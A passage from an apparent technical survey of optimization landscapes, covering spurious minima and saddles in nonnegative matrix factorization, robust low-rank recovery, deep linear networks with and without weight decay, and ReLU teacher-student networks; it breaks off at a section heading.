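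About 52% of starting points lead to this trap when all eight entries are drawn uniformly at random from a very small interval above zero and the steps are small. The first three rows grow fastest and line up with the average of their starting directions. If that direction lies between 35.3 and 54.7 degrees from the first axis, the last row shrinks to zero and the run ends at a spurious minimum.

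Projected gradient descent can even converge to a point that is not a local minimum. Suppose the first three rows point 30 degrees from the first axis and the last row starts at (0.1, 0.01). The larger first entry of the last row quickly pushes the second to zero, then decays to zero itself. Increasing the second entry from there would lower the loss. The same happens from all nearby starting points, so the theorem that gradient descent almost never converges to a strict saddle does not extend to this constrained method.

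In *Convergence to Second-Order Stationarity for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, Panageas, Skoulakis and colleagues (2020) modified the Lee-Seung algorithm, a standard method that multiplies entries by positive factors instead of projecting them. They proved that their version avoids saddle points, but this does not rule out convergence to spurious local minima such as the one in the clustering example.

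### Bad landscapes on easy problems

We should expect some spurious minima in nonnegative problems because the general task is hard. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Second-order Riemannian Optimization for K-means Clustering* that it is NP-hard to decide whether a matrix can be written as UUᵀ with U ≥ 0. If simple descent always solved such problems quickly, it would be an efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem.

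This does not explain the clustering example, which anyone can solve by checking which rows of M are identical. Its spurious minimum comes from how the factored form represents the problem, not from any computational difficulty in the data, so a bad landscape is not evidence that a problem is hard.

Gradient methods also often do well on nonnegative problems in practice. Bjorck, Kabra and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the Loss Landscape in Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, offer an explanation that does not require every local minimum to be global. They studied a model with a planted solution and proved that, with high probability, the gradients point toward the final minimizer. They observed the same tendency on many real data sets, and their analysis predicts that it becomes more likely as the number of parameters grows. This result describes typical cases, so specially constructed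 bad instances can still exist.

Zhang suggests that extra constraints, such as one on the norm of the factors, may make a guarantee possible again. The evidence comes from K-means clustering, which divides data into K groups around their centers. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Optimal K-means Clustering via Nonnegative Low-rank Semidefinite Programming*, required the squared entries of a nonnegative U to add up to K and each row of UUᵀ to add up to 1. In a correct clustering, the entry of UUᵀ for two points in the same cluster is 1 divided by the size of the cluster, so both conditions hold. The second condition also excludes the trap described above, whose last row is zero and so cannot add up to 1.

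Zhuang and colleagues proved that their method converges quickly from a starting point near the solution, and in their experiments it also converged from random starting points. On three standard data sets, it put 16% to 23% of the points in the wrong cluster on average, compared with 37% to 47% for nonnegative factorization without the two extra constraints. Both methods used random starts and the same search rank. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of the landscape, because dropping the constraints also changes the global minimum, which may be a worse clustering.

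Xu and colleagues tested the landscape more directly. They generated 500 points from well-separated Gaussian clusters and ran a second-order method from 50 random starts, tracking the smallest Hessian eigenvalue to check that it had not stopped at a saddle. The runs consistently reached the global optimum, with no clustering errors. They assume, but have not proved, that the landscape is benign, and they limit this assumption to data whose clusters are far enough apart to recover exactly. Their method adds a logarithmic penalty that keeps the entries of U positive. When they gave this penalty too much weight, the method became trapped in local minima, and raising the search rank then did improve the results.

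## Noisy recovery when the rank is overestimated

Landscape theorems explain successful recovery only if the global minima of the loss give the ground truth. When some measurements are wrong and the search rank is too high, the ground truth may not even be a local minimum, as in robust PCA. *Can Learning Be Explained By Local Optimality In Low-rank Matrix Recovery?* (Ma and Fattahi, 2023) proved this for matrix sensing and completion, where a simple descent method can still recover the ground truth.

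They consider a d × d matrix M of true rank r and a search rank k above r. Each measurement is bᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, M⟩ + εᵢ, where the error εᵢ is zero except with probability p, and may then be very large. In the symmetric case, the loss is

f(U) = (1/m) Σᵢ |⟨Aᵢ, UUᵀ⟩ − bᵢ|,

where U has k columns. With squared errors, a few huge errors would dominate the fit. This loss, called the L1 loss, limits their influence because the absolute value has the same slope for large and small errors. Any U with UUᵀ = M is a true solution.

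### Why the global minima fit the noise

A high search rank makes it possible to fit the measurement errors too. In the asymmetric case with k = d, the product LRᵀ can be any d × d matrix, so it can match up to d² independent measurements exactly, including the wrong ones. Such a fit has zero loss, while a true solution has a loss equal to the average size of the errors.

The same thing happens when M is the 3 × 3 all-ones matrix, every entry is observed, and an error changes the bottom right entry from 1 to 2. With search rank 1, the true solution (1, 1, 1) has a total absolute error of 1. It is a strict local minimum, because any small change adds more error to the eight clean entries than it removes from the corrupted one. With search rank 2, adding a second column (0, 0, t) changes only the bottom right entry of the fit, to 1 + t². The total error falls as 1 − t² and reaches zero at t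 = 1, where the fit reproduces the corrupted matrix.

With search rank 2, the true solution is therefore a strict saddle. For a loss with kinks, this means that no direction lowers the loss at first order, but for every small γ, the loss is lower by order γ² at some point within distance γ.

### Symmetric sensing

Suppose the Aᵢ have independent Gaussian entries and p is below 1/2. Let E = UUᵀ − M. Moving from a true solution to U raises the loss by at least

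(1/m) (Σ |⟨Aᵢ, E⟩| over clean measurements − Σ |⟨Aᵢ, E⟩| over corrupted ones).

Clean measurements are in the majority, so this is positive for a typical E. For it to be positive for every E up to a given rank, the number of measurements must be of order d times that rank. First-order changes in UUᵀ have rank at most 2r, so on the order of dr measurements are enough to make every true solution a critical point. But E itself can have rank k + r, so making the true solutions global minima takes on the order of dk measurements.

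With fewer measurements, the spare columns can fit the errors. A true solution can be rotated so that k − r of its columns are zero. Replacing those columns with a small matrix V changes UUᵀ by VVᵀ, which raises the loss on the clean measurements by at most about 0.8‖VVᵀ‖. On the corrupted measurements, a well-chosen V lowers the loss by a constant times √(pd(k − r)/m) · ‖VVᵀ‖. This decrease exceeds the increase when m is below a small constant times pd(k − r).

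| Number of measurements | True solutions |
|---|---|
| below order dr | no method can recover M exactly |
| between order dr and order dk | strict saddles |
| above order dk | the global minima |

The constants behind these orders depend on p. The theorems guarantee strict saddles only if k − r is larger than a constant times r/p, so they require a very high search rank when errors are rare.

For k = d, a simpler argument avoids this restriction. The loss is convex in X = UUᵀ, so if an allowed X has a lower loss than M, every point between M and X does too, including points arbitrarily close to M. Every allowed matrix near M comes from some U near the true solution. A true solution that is not a global minimum is therefore not a local minimum either.

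### Asymmetric sensing

With separate factors L and R, true solutions can differ in rank. If the spare columns of L are zero, the spare columns of R can contain anything without changing LRᵀ. When those columns of R are nonzero, a small change to the spare columns of L changes the product at first order, which makes it easier to fit the errors.

For rectangular matrices, d now stands for the larger dimension. Ma and Fattahi proved that between order dr and order dk measurements, true solutions whose factors both have low rank are strict saddles. True solutions whose factors have ranks adding up to more than 2k/3 are not critical points, so a method that converges to critical points cannot end at them. Above order dk, all true solutions are global minima. The proof that some solutions are not critical points assumes that one dimension is smaller than the other by a constant factor, though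 this assumption may be an artifact of the proof.

### Completion

In matrix completion, more observations do not turn the true solutions into minima, because a spare column of U can fit a single wrong entry without changing the others, as in the 3 × 3 example. A Gaussian measurement involves every entry of the matrix, so changing UUᵀ to fit one error also worsens the fit to the clean measurements.

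In the symmetric case, a single positive error on an observed diagonal entry prevents any true solution from being a local minimum, even when k = r + 1 and every entry is observed. The error must be positive because a spare column can only increase the diagonal of UUᵀ.

In the asymmetric case, the sign doesn't matter, because a spare column of L and a spare column of R can have opposite signs. For any constant fraction of errors, however small, at least one true solution is not a critical point when k > r. When k > 2r, a true solution is not a local minimum if the ranks of L and R add up to less than k.

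If one of M's singular vectors has all its weight on a single coordinate, no true solution of bounded size is a critical point, even when k = r. Gong and colleagues exclude such matrices by assuming incoherence.

### The subgradient method finds them anyway

The subgradient method is gradient descent for losses with kinks. At a kink it uses any slope between the slopes on either side, and its steps usually shrink over time. Ma and Fattahi ran it on 40 × 40 matrices of rank 2 with search rank 40, starting from small random factors. It converged to a true solution in both sensing and completion, with symmetric and asymmetric factors. It did so even in asymmetric sensing cases with up to 1,600 measurements, where the global minima fit all the errors exactly.

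In an earlier paper, *Global Convergence of Sub-gradient Method for Robust Matrix Recovery*, Ma and Fattahi (2022) proved that for symmetric sensing, the sub-gradient method comes within any chosen distance of M if it starts close enough to zero in a suitable direction. Up to logarithmic factors, the required number of measurements is of order κ⁴dr²/(1 − p)², where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of M. This number does not depend on k, and p may exceed 1/2. In the proof, the part of UUᵀ that matches M grows exponentially while the rest stays small.

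The starting point matters because the ground truth does not minimize the loss. In one experiment, a starting scale of 10⁻¹⁵ led to the ground truth, while a starting scale of 1 led to a high-rank matrix with a lower loss.

Starting near a true solution is a better test of whether true solutions attract the method than starting near zero. The final error of a run that starts near zero depends on the size of the starting point, so the run might stop near a true solution only because its steps have become too small to leave it. In 2023 Ma and Fattahi started near a true solution for 20 × 20 matrices of rank 3, with search rank 20, 90 measurements and errors in about 10% of them. They added Gaussian noise with variance 5 × 10⁻⁵ to each entry of the true solution, which moved it by about 0.14. Many runs then converged to a true solution at a linear rate, although the global minima had zero loss.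 The same happened in the asymmetric case with 170 measurements.

Local optimality cannot explain why these runs recover M, because a method that escaped saddles and found a global minimum would return the wrong matrix.

### Active and non-active saddles

As in robust PCA, the saddle-avoidance theorems do not apply, because the loss has kinks. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2019), in *Proximal methods avoid active strict saddles of weakly convex functions*, show what can go wrong with the function

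(|x| + |y|)² − 2x² = y² − x² + 2|xy|.

The function falls as −x² along the x-axis, so the origin has negative curvature in that direction. But when x and y are positive, descent with very small steps changes x at the rate 2x − 2y and y at the rate −2x − 2y. If the starting point is within 22.5 degrees of the y-axis, x reaches zero first. The kink then pushes x back to zero from both sides while y decays, so descent ends at the origin, which is a saddle. This happens for a quarter of all starting directions.

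A kink does not always trap descent. On |x| − y², the kink also drives x to zero, but the loss along the y-axis is −y², so y moves away from zero unless it starts there. The y-axis here is an active manifold, a smooth surface through the critical point such that the loss is smooth along the surface and its slope stays bounded away from zero off it. A strict saddle is active if it lies on such a surface and the loss curves downward along that surface. Davis and Drusvyatskiy proved that suitable proximal methods, which limit each step with a penalty on the distance moved, almost never converge to active strict saddles from a random start.

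The true solution in the 3 × 3 example is a non-active saddle. Suppose the first column starts at (1, 1, 1) and the second is small. Let a be the component of the second column along (1, −1, 0)/√2, and b its component along (1, 1, −2)/√6. The component along (1, 1, 1) only rotates the factor. Once the first column has adjusted, the total error is, to second order,

1 + (3/2)(a² − b²) + √3|ab|,

which has the same form as Davis and Drusvyatskiy's function. With very small steps, the run converges to M if (a, b) starts within 15 degrees of the a-axis, which is true of one in six directions. From almost all other directions, b grows and the factor begins to fit the wrong entry.

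In 2023 Ma and Fattahi conjectured that true solutions that are not minima can be non-active saddles. Wang, Ma and Fattahi proved this for Gaussian sensing in *On the Absence of Identifiable Manifolds in Finite-Max Composite Optimization* (2026). In the symmetric case, every true solution is non-active with high probability if k ≥ r + 1, d ≥ r + 2, fewer than half of the measurements have errors, and m is at least of order dr. In the asymmetric case, the theorem covers only balanced true solutions, those with LᵀL = RᵀR. The rank must be overestimated, because at k = r the true solutions are active critical points.

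Wang and colleagues think this is why the subgradient method fails to escape. The theorem shows only that the guarantee of escape does not apply, and descent can sometimes escape without it. For example, the origin is also a non-active critical point of |xy| − x² − y², but descent from any other point moves away from it. The theorem also doesn't give the share of starting points that lead to a true solution, and it doesn't cover matrix completion.

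Non-active saddles are also fragile. Davis and Drusvyatskiy note that, for a broad class of losses, adding almost any linear function makes every remaining strict saddle active. In Wang and colleagues' 50 paired runs of overparameterized sensing, the method converged to M on the original loss but not after a small random perturbation of the problem.

When the search rank is not too high, a loss with kinks can still behave as the benign-landscape argument predicts. For rank-1 symmetric robust PCA, Cai, Lai and Li proved that the subgradient method reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point if the steps are small enough and shrink in inverse proportion to the step number (*Global convergence of the subgradient method for robust signal recovery*, 2026).

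### Depth flattens the landscape

Adding layers can make it harder for descent to leave a true solution. *Blessing of Nonconvexity in Deep Linear Models* (Ma and Fattahi, 2022) studies linear regression with an L1 loss, fewer samples than coefficients, and some grossly wrong outputs. The unknown coefficients are nonnegative and mostly zero. In the model, each coefficient is the product of N weights, one per layer.

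With one layer, the loss is convex, so it has no spurious minima. But with few enough samples, the true coefficients are, with at least constant probability, not a critical point, because fitting the errors lowers the loss at first order.

With N ≥ 2 layers, each weight in the balanced true solution is the N-th root of its coefficient. If a coefficient is zero, its N weights are too, and changing each by γ changes the coefficient by only γᴺ. Ma and Fattahi proved that if fewer than half of the outputs are wrong and there are enough samples, moving every weight by at most γ lowers the loss by at most order γᴺ. For γ = 0.1, γᴺ is 0.01 with two layers and 0.0001 with four. With at least constant probability, some move of this size lowers the loss by order γᴺ, so the true solution is not a local minimum.

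From a small starting point, the subgradient method approaches the balanced solution and stays near it for much longer than it took to get there. Deeper models take longer to train, and the bound on the number of steps to reach accuracy ε grows from about 1/ε with two layers toward 1/ε² as the number of layers N increases. In an example with 500 coefficients and 300 samples, 10% of which contained errors, the one-layer model overfitted, and the three-layer model estimated the coefficients more accurately than the one- and two-layer models.

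The evidence from nonlinear networks is mixed. Ma and Fattahi trained residual networks, a standard type of image classifier, with an L1 loss after randomizing 10% of the training labels. Going from 18 to 50 layers raised test accuracy from 73.7% to 75.2% on the image dataset CIFAR-100 but lowered it from 94.2% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10.

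## Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies an input x by one weight matrix after another, with no activation functions in between, so its output is W_N⋯W₂W₁x. If the columns of X are the training inputs and the columns of Y are their targets, the squared-error loss is

‖W_N⋯W₂W₁X − Y‖².

Depth here means N, the number of weight matrices, but papers count it in different ways. For example, a "three-layer" network in Kawaguchi (2016), *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, has an input layer, one hidden layer and an output layer, so it has two weight matrices. When N = 2 and X is the identity, the loss is that of the factored form LRᵀ with every entry observed. Deep linear networks extend this problem by adding factors.

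Deep linear networks have few direct uses, because a single matrix can compute the same function. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2017) describes them as toy models for studying the loss surfaces of deep networks. The function is linear in the input, but the loss is not convex in the weights, so the model isolates the effect of multiplying layers together. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2014) found that these networks behave in some ways like nonlinear ones during training.

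When XXᵀ is invertible, the loss is a constant plus ‖(W_N⋯W₁ − W\*)X‖², where W\* = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ is the least-squares solution. If the inputs are also whitened (XXᵀ = I), training amounts to factoring W\* into N matrices. The network can represent W\* if every hidden layer has at least as many units as the rank of W\*. Otherwise the best product is the closest matrix to W\* whose rank is at most the width of the narrowest layer.

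### No spurious minima

Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that every local minimum is global for networks with two weight matrices, and conjectured the same for more. Kawaguchi proved the conjecture in 2016. Laurent and von Brecht extended the result to other losses. *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network* (Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra, 2026) removed most of the conditions on the data for squared error. In the table, Σ stands for (W\*X)(W\*X)ᵀ, which measures how the best linear predictions vary.

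| Year | Weight matrices | Loss | Hidden widths | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 2 | squared error | below the input and output widths, which are equal | XXᵀ and XYᵀ invertible, eigenvalues of Σ distinct |
| 2016 | any number | squared error | any | XXᵀ and XYᵀ of full rank, eigenvalues of Σ distinct, no more outputs than inputs |
| 2017 | any number | any convex differentiable loss | at least the input width or at least the output width | any |
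| 2026 | any number | squared error | any | XXᵀ invertible |

The 2017 proof is short. For two matrices, the loss is f(W₂W₁), where f is differentiable and convex. Let G be the gradient of f at W₂W₁. Suppose the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, and (W₁, W₂) is a local minimum.

1. Both partial gradients are zero, so W₂ᵀG = 0 and GW₁ᵀ = 0. If the columns of W₁ are linearly independent, the second equation gives G = 0.
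2. If they are not, some unit vector u satisfies uᵀW₁ = 0. Adding δwuᵀ to W₂ then leaves the product unchanged for every vector w and every number δ.
3. For small δ, the new point is close to the old one and has the same loss, so it is a local minimum too. Its partial gradients are therefore zero, which gives (W₂ + δwuᵀ)ᵀG = 0.
4. Subtracting W₂ᵀG = 0 leaves δu(wᵀG) = 0 for every w, so G = 0.

Because f is convex, G = 0 means that no matrix gives a lower loss. For more than two matrices, the proof changes several of them in the same way, one after another. If the output is narrower than the input, transposing everything reduces the problem to this case. The third step fails at a saddle, since nearby points with the same loss need not be critical.

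The width condition matters for losses other than squared error. In Cheng and Ge's example of uneven sampling, the loss weights some squared errors seven times as heavily as others, but it is still a convex function of the matrix. A network with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs can only produce matrices of rank 1. For this network, the wrong fit, with 0.75 on the diagonal and −0.75 off it, remains a spurious local minimum when the two factors are separate.

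Differentiability matters too. Laurent and von Brecht give an example with one input, one hidden unit and two outputs x and y, whose loss is |x| + max(1 − y, 0) up to a constant. Let the first weight be w and the two output weights a and b, so that x = wa and y = wb. At w = 0, a = 1 and b = 0 the loss is 1, although the best value is 0. Near this point the loss is 1 + |w|a − wb, which is at least 1 because |b| ≤ a there, so the point is a spurious local minimum. If x² replaced |x|, the loss nearby would be 1 + w²a² − wb, which is below 1 when b is small and positive and w is positive and much smaller.

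### The critical points

For squared error with whitened inputs, the product W_N⋯W₁ at each critical point keeps some of the singular components of W\* exactly and drops the others. Apart from the constant, the loss is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) labels each critical point with a string of zeros and ones that records which components the product keeps.

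If W\* = diag(3, 2, 1) and no hidden layer has fewer than three units, the loss takes eight different values at critical points, from 0 to 14. If one hidden layer has a single unit, the product can keep only one component. Keeping 3 is best and gives a loss of 5, while keeping 2 gives a loss of 10. Lejay and colleagues construct a path out of such suboptimal points by rotating the kept direction toward a better one. After a rotation by θ, the loss is 10 − 5 sin²θ, which decreases along the whole path and reaches 5 at θ = 90°.

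They also study the set of products that no additional matrix on the input side could improve. They call this set the critical thalweg, after the geographers' word for the line along a valley floor, and it contains every critical point. In their experiments, gradient descent quickly moved toward this set and then passed by the critical points that were not minima.

### What depth does to the saddles

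Kawaguchi proved that every saddle is strict when the network has two weight matrices, so the landscape is benign. With three or more, some saddles are non-strict, like the one at the origin of (w₁w₂w₃ − 1)², where the Hessian is zero. If all three weights equal t, the loss is (1 − t³)², which falls by about 2t³ for small positive t, compared with about 2t² for two weights.

Non-strict saddles also occur away from the origin. Let W\* = diag(2, 1) and let all three weight matrices equal diag(s, 0), where s³ = 2. The product then keeps the larger component and misses the smaller one. To add the missing component, the zero diagonal entries of all three matrices must grow together, which lowers the loss only at third order. Off-diagonal changes do not help at second order because they add more error than they remove. If the product kept 1 and missed 2, some off-diagonal changes would lower the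 loss at second order, so the saddle would be strict.

Kawaguchi shows that a saddle is strict if the product of all the matrices between the first and the last has rank equal to the smallest hidden width. In the example, the middle matrix has rank 1 and the hidden layers have width 2, so the condition does not hold. Kawaguchi left open how to design efficient methods for non-strict saddles.

The theorems on saddle avoidance do not cover non-strict saddles, but gradient descent may still avoid them. In *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks*, Chitour, Liao and Couillet (2018) studied gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. They assumed that the hidden layers are at least as wide as the output. Gradient flow keeps the difference Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ − WⱼWⱼᵀ constant for each pair of neighboring layers. They used this to show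 that the weights stay bounded, so gradient flow converges to a critical point at any depth. For networks with two weight matrices and almost all data, they proved that it reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point. They left the case of more matrices as a conjecture.

The conjecture is easy to check when each layer has one unit. In (w₁w₂w₃ − 1)², every critical point other than a global minimum has at least two weights equal to zero. Gradient flow keeps the difference between any two squared weights constant, so two weights can both converge to zero only if they start with equal magnitudes. A random start has probability zero of satisfying this, so non-strict saddles almost surely do not trap gradient flow. The same argument works for any number of weights.

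The saddles do slow gradient descent down. Suppose all N weights start at 0.01, and gradient descent on (w₁⋯w_N − 1)² uses a step size of 0.01. The table shows roughly how many steps the weights need to reach 0.1.

| Weights N | Steps from 0.01 to 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 120 |
| 3 | 4,500 |
| 4 | 250,000 |
| 5 | 17 million |

With two weights, each step multiplies them by about the same factor. With more than two, the growth rate depends on the size of the weights, so training takes far longer when they start small.

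### How long training takes

Depth, like a small starting scale, can slow training. Shamir (2018) showed in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* that, for networks with one unit per layer and standard random starting weights, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows exponentially with depth under mild assumptions on the loss.

If the weights are initialized as standard Gaussians, the average square of their product is 1 at any depth. But the average of log|w| is about −0.635, so a typical product of N weights has size e^(−0.635N), which is about 10⁻¹⁴ for 50 weights. The gradient with respect to each weight contains the product of the other 49, so it is usually tiny too, and gradient descent barely moves. Training is therefore impractically slow, even though the network has no spurious minima and gradient flow would reach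 a global minimum from almost every start.

Wide layers largely remove this problem at initialization. If every layer has 1,000 units and the random weights have variance 1/1,000, each layer averages over many weights, so the length of a signal typically changes by only about 16% after 50 layers.

*Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Du and Hu, 2019) proved that gradient descent from a random Gaussian start converges to a global minimum at a linear rate if every hidden layer is wide enough. It is enough for each hidden layer to have on the order of N · r · κ³ units per output, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of weight matrices and r and κ are the rank and condition number of the input data. Gradient descent then comes within ε of the lowest loss in O(κ log(1/ε)) steps. This width is large. With 10 weight matrices, inputs of rank 784 and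 10 outputs, the formula gives 78,400 units per layer even when κ is 1 and the constants and logarithms are left out.

Arora, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, put conditions on the starting point instead. They assumed whitened inputs and hidden layers at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output. Gradient descent then converges at a linear rate if the start meets two conditions:

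- Neighboring layers are approximately balanced, meaning that Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ is close to WⱼWⱼᵀ.
- The starting loss is lower than the loss of any product that lacks full rank.

Violating either condition can make gradient descent fail. With a single output, one random initialization scheme satisfies both with constant probability.

The second condition makes the initial loss lower than the loss at every saddle, because at these widths the product lacks full rank at every critical point that is not a global minimum. For W\* = diag(3, 2, 1), the loss at zero is 14 and the best product of rank 2 has a loss of 1, so the initialization must already remove about 93% of the loss at zero. Du and Hu use width to avoid the saddles, and Arora and colleagues use a good initialization, so neither proof shows that gradient descent escapes non-strict saddles quickly.

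### Kawaguchi's extension to nonlinear networks

Kawaguchi also applied the linear theorem to ReLU networks. The output of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from the inputs to the output. Each path's term is the product of its input value, the weights along the path, and a switch Z that is 1 if every unit on the path is active and 0 otherwise. In a real network, the switches depend on the input and the weights.

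Kawaguchi assumed instead that every switch equals 1 with the same probability ρ, independently of the inputs and weights. Averaging over the switches then replaces each Z with ρ. Dividing the average output by ρ gives exactly the output of a linear network with the same weights, so every result about the linear landscape also applies to the averaged network.

This improved on the spin-glass analysis by Choromanska and colleagues, which needed seven assumptions and produced a loss that did not depend on the targets. Kawaguchi kept only weaker versions of two of those assumptions. But the independence assumption removes the source of the network's nonlinearity, the input's effect on which units are active. For example, a ReLU unit that computes max(0, wx) with w > 0 is active exactly when x is positive. Choromanska and colleagues had already called the assumption unrealistic, and Kawaguchi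 acknowledged that the theory does not directly apply to practical networks.

Kawaguchi's loss also averages the network's output before squaring the error. Even if the switches were random and independent, the average squared error would contain a further term for their variance, so the theorem does not describe it. For one path with three weights, an input of 1, a target of 1 and ρ = 1/2, Kawaguchi's loss is proportional to (w₁w₂w₃ − 1)². The average squared error is proportional to (w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² + (w₁w₂w₃)², which is smallest when the product is 1/2 rather than 1.

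### Weight decay

People often train networks with weight decay, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss. According to *The loss surface of deep linear networks* (2018), almost all earlier results on these networks leave it out. This matters because weight decay can create spurious minima when there are three or more weight matrices.

Consider the loss

(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² + 0.1(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²).

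At the origin the loss is 1, the gradient is zero, and the Hessian is 0.2 times the identity. The origin is therefore a strict local minimum. To find the other critical points, let p = w₁w₂w₃ and multiply the derivative with respect to each weight by that weight. This gives

2(p − 1)p + 0.2wᵢ² = 0

for each i, so all three weights have the same magnitude w. The equation also requires p to lie between 0 and 1, so p = w³, and for nonzero weights it reduces to w⁴ − w + 0.1 = 0. The two positive solutions are about 0.100 and 0.964. At the larger one the product is about 0.896 and the loss is 0.29, which is the global minimum. The origin is a spurious minimum with more than three times this loss.

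The smaller solution is a strict saddle with a loss of about 1.001. The loss must reach at least this value on any path from the origin to the global minimum, so the origin lies in a bad basin, though a very shallow one. Still, if every weight starts with a magnitude below 0.1, the largest weight keeps shrinking under gradient flow and the run ends at the origin. Starting closer to zero does not help, although small initializations led to the ground truth in the noisy recovery problems.

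Depth affects how quickly the error falls near the origin, compared with how quickly the weight-decay penalty grows. If all N weights equal t, the penalty grows like t², while the error falls like tᴺ. With two weights, both changes are of order t², and for a decay coefficient of 0.1 the Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 2.2 and −1.8, so the origin is a strict saddle. With three or more weights, the penalty grows by more than the error falls close to the origin, however small the coefficient is.

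Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, classified all the critical points for matrices. They assume whitened inputs but allow any widths and repeated singular values. With the same decay coefficient c for every layer, all the weight matrices at a critical point have the same nonzero singular values. The problem then splits into separate scalar problems. For each singular value y of W\*, one chooses s to make

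(sᴺ − y)² + cNs²

as small as possible. This function can have one minimum at s = 0 and another at a positive s, as in the example. For three or more matrices, a critical point of the full loss is a local minimum exactly when every positive s is at the second kind of minimum and the product keeps the largest singular values of W\*. If it drops a larger value and keeps a smaller one, the point is a strict saddle.

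For the earlier example with W\* = diag(2, 1) and three 2 × 2 matrices, the table compares balanced critical points without weight decay to the corresponding points with a weight decay coefficient of 0.1. With weight decay, the kept values are slightly smaller than 2 and 1.

| Values kept | Loss without decay | Type | Loss with decay | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | non-strict saddle | 5 | spurious minimum |
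| 1 only | 4 | strict saddle | 4.29 | strict saddle |
| 2 only | 1 | non-strict saddle | 1.47 | spurious minimum |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | global minimum | 0.76 | global minimum |

Weight decay turns both non-strict saddles in the table into spurious minima. Chen and colleagues prove that, except at isolated values of the decay coefficients, every critical point is either a local minimum or a strict saddle. The landscape is partially benign with or without weight decay. Every local minimum is global when there is no weight decay, but some saddles are not strict. Adding weight decay usually makes every saddle strict but introduces some spurious local minima.

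Gradient descent then almost always converges to a local minimum, and under a mild condition on the widths it does so at a linear rate. The starting point determines which minimum it reaches, so the result may still be poor. Kawaguchi's conclusion that bad local minima in a deep nonlinear model come only from its nonlinear activations holds for the plain squared error, but not with weight decay, where the linear model already has bad local minima.

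### Uniqueness and sharpness

Weight decay simplifies the set of global minima. *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* proves that they all have the same product W_N⋯W₁, except when the target matrix lies in a set of volume zero. The minima can divide this product among the layers differently, but each layer's norm is the same in all of them.

In the three-weight example, the exception occurs at a decay coefficient of about 0.397, where the loss is 1 whether the product of the weights is 0 or 0.5. Below this value, the global minimum has a nonzero product. Between 0.397 and about 0.472, the origin is the global minimum and the nonzero solution is a spurious local minimum. Above 0.472, the origin is the only critical point, so the landscape has no spurious minima, but the network at that minimum outputs zero for every input.

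Weight decay also affects sharpness, which is often measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at a minimum. Near a minimum, gradient descent with step size α is unstable if this eigenvalue exceeds 2/α. Without weight decay, the global minima of (w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² form a surface on which the largest eigenvalue is

2(1/w₁² + 1/w₂² + 1/w₃²).

For the loss (w₁w₂w₃ − 1)², the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 6 at (1, 1, 1) but about 20,000 at (10, 10, 0.01). Both points have zero loss, but with a step size of 0.01, gradient descent is stable near the first and unstable near the second.

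In *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Kamber and Parhi (2025) derived an exact formula for the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at any global minimum, assuming no weight decay and a network that can fit the target exactly. They used it in experiments to verify that gradient descent leaves a minimum that is too sharp for its step size. The step size therefore helps determine which global minimum gradient descent reaches, which cannot be predicted from the absence of spurious minima.

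When each layer has one unit and the decay coefficient is not at the exceptional value, the Hessian has the same eigenvalues at every global minimum, so they are all equally sharp. In the example with a coefficient of 0.1, these eigenvalues are 0.4, 0.4 and about 4.98. The spurious minimum at the origin is flatter, with eigenvalues of 0.2, so a preference for flat minima would not lead gradient descent away from it.

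### What linearity leaves out

Adding depth to a linear network does not expand the set of functions it can represent. For squared error without weight decay, one can find the best product of the weight matrices by solving linear equations and, if a hidden layer is narrow, truncating a singular value decomposition. No function that a linear network can represent is therefore hard to learn. By contrast, Kawaguchi notes that Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that training even a three-node nonlinear network is NP-hard.

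The parity of two bits illustrates the gap. Each bit is 1 or −1, the target is their product x₁x₂, and all four inputs are equally likely. The target has zero correlation with each bit, so the least-squares solution is W\* = 0. A linear network of any depth has no spurious minima on this problem, but every global minimum predicts zero for all four inputs, with a mean squared error of 1. A small ReLU network can compute the target exactly, but *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) shows that such nonlinear activations can also introduce spurious minima.

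## Small ReLU networks that learn from a network of the same kind

A nonlinear network could have spurious minima because its data are noisy or no setting of its weights fits them. To rule out these causes, researchers generate the targets with a "teacher" network and train a "student" network of the same form to reproduce them. The landscape still has spurious minima, and when the two networks are the same size, gradient descent often ends in one.

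The teacher has k neurons with weight vectors v₁, …, v_k, and the student has n neurons with weight vectors w₁, …, wₙ. Each neuron outputs ReLU(w·x) = max(0, w·x), and both networks simply add up the outputs of their neurons. The inputs are vectors x of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and training minimizes the population loss

F = ½ E[(Σᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x) − Σⱼ ReLU(vⱼ·x))²],

where E is the average over all inputs. The teacher's weight vectors are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other.

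These conditions are very favorable. When n ≥ k, the student can match the target exactly by copying the teacher. The targets contain no noise, and training on the population loss is equivalent to having unlimited data. The loss also has an explicit formula, since the average of ReLU(w·x)ReLU(v·x) is ‖w‖‖v‖(sin θ + (π − θ)cos θ)/2π, where θ is the angle between w and v.

### A proof by computer

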